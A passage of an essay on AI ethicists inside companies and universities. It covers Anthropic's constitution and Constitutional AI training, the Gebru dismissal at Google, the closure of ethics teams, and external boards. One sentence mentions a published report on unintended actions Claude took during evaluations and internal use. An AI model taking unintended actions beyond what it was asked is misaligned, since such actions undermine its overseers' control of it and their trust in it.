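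Lange and colleagues wanted to know why some workshops engaged engineers and others did not. They attribute the difference to epistemic trust, the degree to which participants find the workshop, its facilitators and its content credible. They divide this trust into five dimensions and list 24 ways it can fail.

| Dimension | What participants need to believe | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The questions bear on decisions in their own project | Talk of fairness or autonomy never reaches a technical choice |
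| Inclusivity | Everyone can speak and disagree | Senior engineers dominate and junior ones defer |
| Agency | The questions are theirs to answer | The team leaves them to lawyers, managers or users |
| Authority | The facilitators know enough to be worth hearing | A facilitator misunderstands the technology |
| Alignment | The discussion helps their work | The team puts ethics off as a launch approaches |

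Trust could disappear quickly. In one workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the team's system architecture, and several engineers visibly withdrew. A colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still held, and the engineers rejoined the discussion. In another workshop, a senior manager spoke first and presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made. The junior staff stayed quiet until the facilitators had everyone write down their answers before speaking, and by the afternoon some were challenging him.

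Those failures have fairly practical remedies. Responsibility deflection is harder to correct, because engineers who say that the lawyers should decide may be describing their company accurately. What Lange and colleagues call co-optation risk is harder still. Facilitators win a team's trust partly by connecting ethics to its goals, but the more they present ethics as good for the product, the less able they may be to question the product's direction. The doctoral student who avoided the word "ethics" had the same problem. Lange and colleagues regard this risk as a lasting tension that voluntary participation can ease but not remove.

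The workshops' lasting effect depended largely on what teams wrote down. When teams put responsibility objectives into their project plans, the facilitators found signs that they kept paying attention to them. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect. Even written objectives could be dropped after a reorganisation, though. One team's project changed soon after its workshop, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. The company-wide presentation and internal website it had also produced outlasted the objectives and interested neighbouring teams.

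This is useful evidence about how to run a workshop, but weaker evidence that workshops change what Google builds. The programme followed up with teams only where it could, did not formally measure outcomes and had no comparison group. The teams had volunteered, so they were probably more open to ethics than most. All seven authors work or worked for Google or Google DeepMind, and several had a stake in the programme's success, as the paper acknowledges. A team may in principle use a workshop to decide not to pursue an aim at all, but no team gave up a product in the five episodes the paper recounts. Participants in those episodes spoke more freely, identified risks or revised their commitments.

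### Writing the values a model learns

AI companies also employ philosophers to help decide how a model should behave. Anthropic has written a constitution for its model, Claude, that states the values and conduct the company trains it to follow. The document's primary author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes Claude's character. In an interview for *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), Askell said the constitution is meant to give Claude an understanding of its situation and of what is important, which should help it judge hard cases well. She also said that, for now, models should respond readily to human oversight.

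A document like this has no effect until it is used in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include Askell, described Anthropic's original method. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the researchers used these choices as the reward for further training. Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on people's judgements of harm.

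Unlike the short list of principles in that experiment, the current document gives reasons at length, which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents as a better way to get the behaviour the company wants. Claude uses the text to produce training material, such as conversations to which the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the document as the final authority on the company's vision for the model and says that other guidance and training should agree with it. Few ethics owners have had anything comparable, since most had to persuade each product team separately.

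The 2022 experiment is good evidence that written principles can change a model's behaviour, but not that philosophers write better ones. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Anthropic states that the current constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but also that the behaviour may fall short of it. In October 2026 the company published a report, listed on its *Alignment* page, on unintended actions Claude had taken during evaluations and internal use.

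Publishing the document at least helps people interpret such failures. Askell told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that without publication, outsiders who see a model behave badly cannot tell whether its makers intended it. Outsiders still cannot tell which passages affect the model's behavior. About 15 AI safety staff and research fellows met to discuss the constitution on the evening after its publication, and the first recommendation in *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* was more openness about how character training works. Isolating philosophy's contribution would be even harder, because many people inside and outside Anthropic worked on the text, as did several Claude models. The contributors included the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining the company to help design Claude's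 character.

Critics have also questioned the document's form. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents an analysis that finds mostly broad standards in it and few clear-cut rules. Standards can cover unforeseen situations, which is the point of asking for good judgement, but it is harder to show that a model has broken a standard than a rule. An article in Lawfare objected that the language of virtue and good character makes Claude easier to market and to trust while distorting what the model is. Anthropic's reason for the language is that Claude learned from human writing and will probably reason with human concepts anyway. That supports using such words in training, but it does not address the worry about how customers will read them.

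The constitution's authority also depends on Anthropic, which can rewrite it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked the company to promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model on every change, and to say publicly if it overrode either of them. This would not give Askell a veto. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its generally available Claude models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

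Askell's position meets the main conditions of embedded ethics, because she is a trained philosopher who works permanently with the people training the model, while they can still change it. But the ethicist in the Munich proposal questions other people's design decisions, whereas Askell makes some of the central ones herself. This gives her more influence over a product than any embedded ethicist in a laboratory had, and it means that somebody else would have to question those decisions. Her influence is over how Claude behaves, while Anthropic's leaders decide whether to build a more powerful model or sell one to a particular customer.

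Other philosophers at AI companies mostly work further from training. In March, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) named four at Anthropic, including Askell and Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind, "and probably others". The numbers have since grown. Harvey Lederman announced in July that he was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and character. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saying the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers.

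At DeepMind, Iason Gabriel is best known for research on whose values AI should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that it is more important to find fair principles for AI that people can all endorse despite their moral disagreements than to identify the one true moral theory. He later led a long report on the ethics of AI assistants. Julia Haas studies how to test whether a language model is morally competent or merely gives acceptable answers, and Henry Shevlin works on machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI. Such research can go deeper than a product schedule would allow, and other companies can use it. But it affects Google's own models only if the people training them use it, so its effect on products is harder to trace than a constitution's.

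Some philosophers contribute from outside the companies. Samuel Elgin, who consults for AI firms, described his work in a comment on the Daily Nous list. He gives a model a dilemma, usually a moral one, and challenges the weak points in its argument. He then writes an assessment for the company but takes no part in the programming.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document similar to Anthropic's constitution, in 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2025 that the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and other people who think about the ethics of technology. Altman would not name the employees who had made the final decisions and said that he was the person to hold accountable. Hundreds of advisers may well offer a wider range of moral views than a few philosophers on staff. But this kind of consultation is closer to the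 on-call advice that McLennan and colleagues reject than to embedded ethics, because the company chooses the questions and the advisers need not be present when it decides how to use the answers.

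## What happens when ethicists oppose their employer

An ethicist inside an organisation depends on its goodwill. Developers have to share unfinished work and talk frankly about its problems, and they are more likely to do that with a colleague they trust. But the ethicist also needs some independence from the developers, because criticism may delay their launch or embarrass their employer. In technology companies, according to Harvard Business Review (2019), outside critics push ethics owners to challenge the core business while the company rewards predictable results, which adds to the pressure to fit in and makes it harder to object.

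McLennan and colleagues face the same dilemma over who would pay for embedded ethicists. They suggest public money for pilot projects, and think companies may pay later, once ethicists have proved that they help profits. A company that pays ethicists because they help profits has little reason to keep paying when their advice would lower them.

### Ethics washing and capture

*Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) compares ethics washing (ethics work done for show) to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. A company can practise ethics washing even with fiercely critical ethicists, so long as it ignores them. Capture, in which people meant to check an organisation come to serve its interests, instead changes what the ethicists themselves are willing to say or ask.

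In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame accused the whole field of AI ethics of drawing attention away from restrictions and bans on controversial technologies. Ochigame had spent 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito. A government can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or even ban a technology. Ochigame argued that companies can accept the first two options but not the third. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

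Ochigame's main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, the industry group that the Media Lab had joined. In 2018 the Partnership drafted a statement on a California bill to expand the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. The draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. Ochigame and three colleagues objected, because they had concluded from their research that courts should not use these tools at all. The Partnership then added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without a hearing. Ito complained privately that the group weakened what the Media Lab tried to say, but the lab remained a member.

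This is good evidence that an industry group can soften a conclusion academics have reached independently, but weaker evidence that the group planned to do so. As Ochigame points out, none of the Partnership's major firms sold pretrial tools, so they had no product to protect in this case. But capture doesn't require a plan. Ochigame often saw Ito raise moral concerns with executives in a friendly way while asking them for money, and Ito may have been entirely sincere.

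The philosopher Thomas Metzinger also spoke of an "industry" of ethics washing and urged universities to take over the debate, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). Some critics began to treat ethics itself as the problem. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) agrees that companies use the word "ethics" to argue against regulation, but objects to critics who reduce moral philosophy to the boards and self-regulation schemes that companies set up in its name. Bietti sees philosophy as a way of questioning any practice, including those boards. She seems right, since anyone who calls a company's ethics programme a sham is making an ethical judgement.

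Harcourt makes the related point that ethicists' job is not always to oppose AI. An ethicist who approves a product may simply have found it acceptable. We can't judge whether the approval means anything unless we know whether the ethicist could have withheld it.

Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, accepts that misuse does not discredit ethics but asks why companies can misuse it so easily. He partly blames the field's preference for theories and general principles, which a company can publish without enforcing. He would prefer ethicists to start with questions about a particular technology and its politics, and to learn from comparable cases. Embedded ethicists already largely work this way, which should make it harder for companies to use them for show. But specific criticism can also be more threatening to an employer, and an ethicist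 who makes it is not protected by knowing the technology well.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with several Google colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), a draft warned that training such models uses a great deal of energy and money, and that the training text is too vast for anyone to check properly for racist or abusive language. The draft also warned that work on ever larger models draws effort away from other research, and that fluent machine text makes it easy to fool people. One of Google's language models already supported its search engine, so the paper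 questioned research that mattered to the company's main business.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published Gebru's account, which she had emailed to an internal mailing list, along with Google's. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. At a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract it by the following week. Google would not tell her who had criticised the paper, and her own manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document.

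According to Vice, Google had also offered to let her take her name off the paper. She agreed to do so if Google met certain conditions, including openness about the review. If it didn't, she wanted to negotiate a leaving date. Google cut off her access in early December, before any negotiation, and objected to the email she had sent.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned. In his account, reviewers got one day instead of the required two weeks, and the paper was submitted to a conference before they replied. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru demanded the names of everyone he had consulted and said she would leave if she didn't get them, so Google accepted her resignation.

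In both accounts, managers told the authors to withdraw the paper and Google refused Gebru's conditions. The accounts differ on whether this was an ordinary review, and the evidence on that somewhat favours Gebru. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft had 128 references and did mention some of the research on smaller models and on measuring bias. A late submission might justify a delay, but the conference had its own reviewers to judge the scholarship. The dispute also went beyond the paper, since Gebru's email was largely about Google's treatment of women and Black employees and urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because nobody acted on them.

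More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Mitchell used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru, and in January 2021 the company locked her account. It dismissed her on 19 February. Google told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell wrote that Gebru's dismissal had traumatised the team and that Google was punishing them for it (Bloomberg News, *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga*, 2021). Companies have good reasons to stop staff from copying files in bulk, but an employee who suspects her employer of wrongdoing has few other ways to gather evidence, since the employer holds nearly all of it.

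On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure but did not publish the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that after the inquiry Google would tie some executive pay to diversity goals, simplify its process for publishing research and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. Dean apologised for how the company had handled the matter. Google had also put Marian Croak, a respected engineer who had not worked on AI ethics, in charge of its ethical AI research.

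The dispute was about publishing a paper, and Gebru had not tried to stop Google from building a language model. If a company will not let its ethics researchers publish a general criticism of a technology, those researchers are unlikely to be able to block a product that uses it. The paper came out in March 2021. Bender, who had tenure and did not work for Google, could discuss the draft with a journalist under her own name, but she asked the journalist not to name her Google co-authors for fear of repercussions.

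### The team closures of 2022 and 2023

Google kept its Ethical AI team after removing its leaders. Three other large companies soon closed whole teams, more because of money and speed than because of any particular objection.

Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team's engineers and ethicists had assessed civil rights and ethics on Facebook and Instagram, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*. A spokesman said Meta still shared the team's goals but thought teams working on specific issues would use the resources better, People Matters reports. Meta planned to reassign most of the staff but did not guarantee their jobs. In November 2023, it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI.

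Elon Musk cut almost half of Twitter's workforce, some 3,700 people, on 4 November 2022, a week after taking over. The cuts removed all or nearly all of the team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Gizmodo credits the team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, with starting the first competition that offered rewards for finding bias in a company's algorithm. The Quint reports that Musk wrote he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The losses were a reason for large cuts, but they hardly explain why this team lost a much larger share of its people than the company as a whole.

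Microsoft's ethics and society team is the best documented of the three. In 2020 it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, and on 6 March 2023 told those who remained that the team was closing, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting and reported on it in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. John Montgomery, a vice president, said the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company could do to society. Montgomery refused, saying the pressures remained the same.

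He also said that the work was moving into the product teams. This resembles the case for embedded ethics, but the transferred staff now belonged to teams under the same pressure to launch, and had lost most of the central group that could support them in a dispute. An organisation can therefore weaken its ethics staff by embedding them, though it is uncertain how far Microsoft did so. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said that hundreds of employees still worked on responsible AI. Former members of the closed team replied that product designers often could not tell how the office's principles applied to their work, and that the team's job had been to show them.

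During testing of Bing Image Creator, which turns written descriptions into pictures, the team found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for the work of artists whose names people searched for. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said that it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns. If both accounts are right, the ethicists changed some technical decisions but could not get their main proposals adopted or delay the launch, even though their memo had warned of damage to Microsoft's brand.

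In March 2023 Microsoft, Meta and Google all told Fortune (2023) that ethics remained a cornerstone of their AI research. Their budgets may have reflected that, but an individual ethicist cannot tell from such a statement whether their team will survive the next reorganisation.

### External boards

Members of an external board usually have careers elsewhere, so the company that appoints them has little power over their livelihoods, but it can still dissolve the board. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in late March 2019 and cancelled it about a week later. Ochigame attributes the cancellation to the backlash over one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who opposed transgender rights. Many of the protesters were Google employees. The council never had a chance to advise on anything, so the episode is better evidence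 about the power of staff acting together than about outside experts.

The board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, lasted longer and was more useful. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In 2022 the company consulted it about arming drones with Tasers, and a majority voted against even a limited trial with police. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive publicly proposed Taser drones as a defence against school shootings. Nine members, most of the board, resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

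The Axon board members had little to lose by resigning together and telling the public why. An employee who does the same loses an income and may be bound by a confidentiality agreement. The board members' resignation probably helped to stop the drones, at least for a time, although others had also heavily criticized the plan. But the board had no veto, and the chief executive had announced the plan despite its vote. Resignation also works only once, because those who leave can no longer see what the company does next. The earlier agreement on facial recognition did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on Axon cameras.

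Gebru had reached a similar view while working at Google. In her last email there, she advised colleagues to look for ways to pressure the company from outside, citing the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had started forcing technology companies to report their diversity figures. Unlike an ethics team or an advisory board, legislators can impose requirements on every company.

### The argument over philosophers in AI companies

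Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies have since hired philosophers, and the charge of ethics washing has returned. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* summarizes critics' suspicions that employing philosophers makes a company's models seem important enough to interest serious people and publicly signals concern for safety. Critics also suspect that even philosophers who can work on whatever they like are ultimately answerable to investors, and that their research may become part of the company's marketing. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) goes further and places the new recruits in a long line of philosophers who sold their skill in argument to the powerful. That history may justify suspicion, but it doesn't establish whether any particular philosopher has changed a company's models.

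The best argument for working inside a company is access to information. Microsoft's team could test Bing Image Creator before the public saw it, when blocking artists' names would still have been easy, whereas an outside academic would have had to wait for the launch. Influencing how a model is trained also requires knowing how the company trains it, and companies keep much of this secret.

The same access can narrow the questions a philosopher asks. A philosopher whose job is to decide how a chatbot should respond to a distressed user is unlikely to spend much time on whether the company should offer such a chatbot. This kind of capture can happen without threats or censorship, even when the philosopher does the job honestly and well. In *When There’s no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues see a similar effect in company-sponsored university research, where questions about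 the accountable use of self-driving cars can replace the question of whether anyone needs them.

Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which shows that an AI company can turn down a powerful customer. In the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026), the philosopher Oisín Keohane mentions the refusal as a reason why the ethics of AI is no longer merely academic, though he also says that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it. The refusal was company policy, not a case of ethicists overruling their employer, so it does not show what Anthropic's philosophers could do if its leaders changed their minds.

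### Ethicists on a university payroll

University posts offer more protection but do not remove the conflict. In *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, Burema (2025) reflects on doing this job at an academic institution. The three difficulties she names are unclear objectives, conflicts of interest, and differences between disciplines over what counts as knowledge. She had to be an auditor, educator, researcher and collaborator at once. These roles conflict, since colleagues may be less open with a collaborator who will later audit them. Burema suggests treating the job as ethnographic fieldwork, in which researchers take part in a community while continually questioning their own position in it. This could help an ethicist notice the early signs of capture, but it gives the ethicist no extra power.

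Herzog and colleagues give examples involving grant-funded projects. In one, based on a real case, a law lecturer refuses to advise a surveillance project that she thinks violates human rights. The applicants list her as its ethics adviser anyway. She complains to the funder but gets no answer, and the project goes ahead. In another, a doctoral student joins a team that has promised to carry out his recommendations, but his colleagues dismiss or ignore them. Commenting on the article, the philosopher Paula Boddington recalled taking a job on a European genomics project almost 20 years earlier and finding she had nothing to do. She believed that her post existed to improve the project's chances of funding.

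An ethicist in this position can leave, but may worry that someone more compliant will take the job. Herzog and colleagues argue that academics should agree as a profession on what they will not do, so that anyone who refuses knows others will too. They admit that academics would find it hard to police their peers, and that universities have little incentive to help because they want the grants. Still, a shared refusal would give ethicists something like the strength the Axon members had when they resigned together.

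McLennan and colleagues offer a smaller safeguard for ethicists who stay. Embedded ethicists must respect confidentiality and intellectual property, but the team could publish a report on the ethical issues it found, the reasons for its decisions, and any remaining disagreements. Readers could then see whether the ethicist had objected and how the developers responded.

The table compares the usual terms of four arrangements. Contracts and local law can change the details.

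| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | What they can see | Whether they can publish | Whether they can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University ethicist on a grant | A public or private funder, through the university | The university; the post may also end with the grant | The project's work, as far as the team shares it | Usually, within confidentiality rules | No, unless the project has agreed to give them a say |
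| Company employee | The company | The company | Unreleased products and internal plans, if colleagues involve them | Usually only with the company's approval | Rarely; executives normally decide |
| External board | Usually the company, if anyone | The company, which can dissolve the board | What the company chooses to show them | Depends on the terms, though members can resign publicly | No veto as a rule; public resignations may add pressure |
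| Outside academic | A university, sometimes with company money | The university, within the limits of tenure | Released products and public documents | Yes | No, except by persuading the public, courts or legislators |
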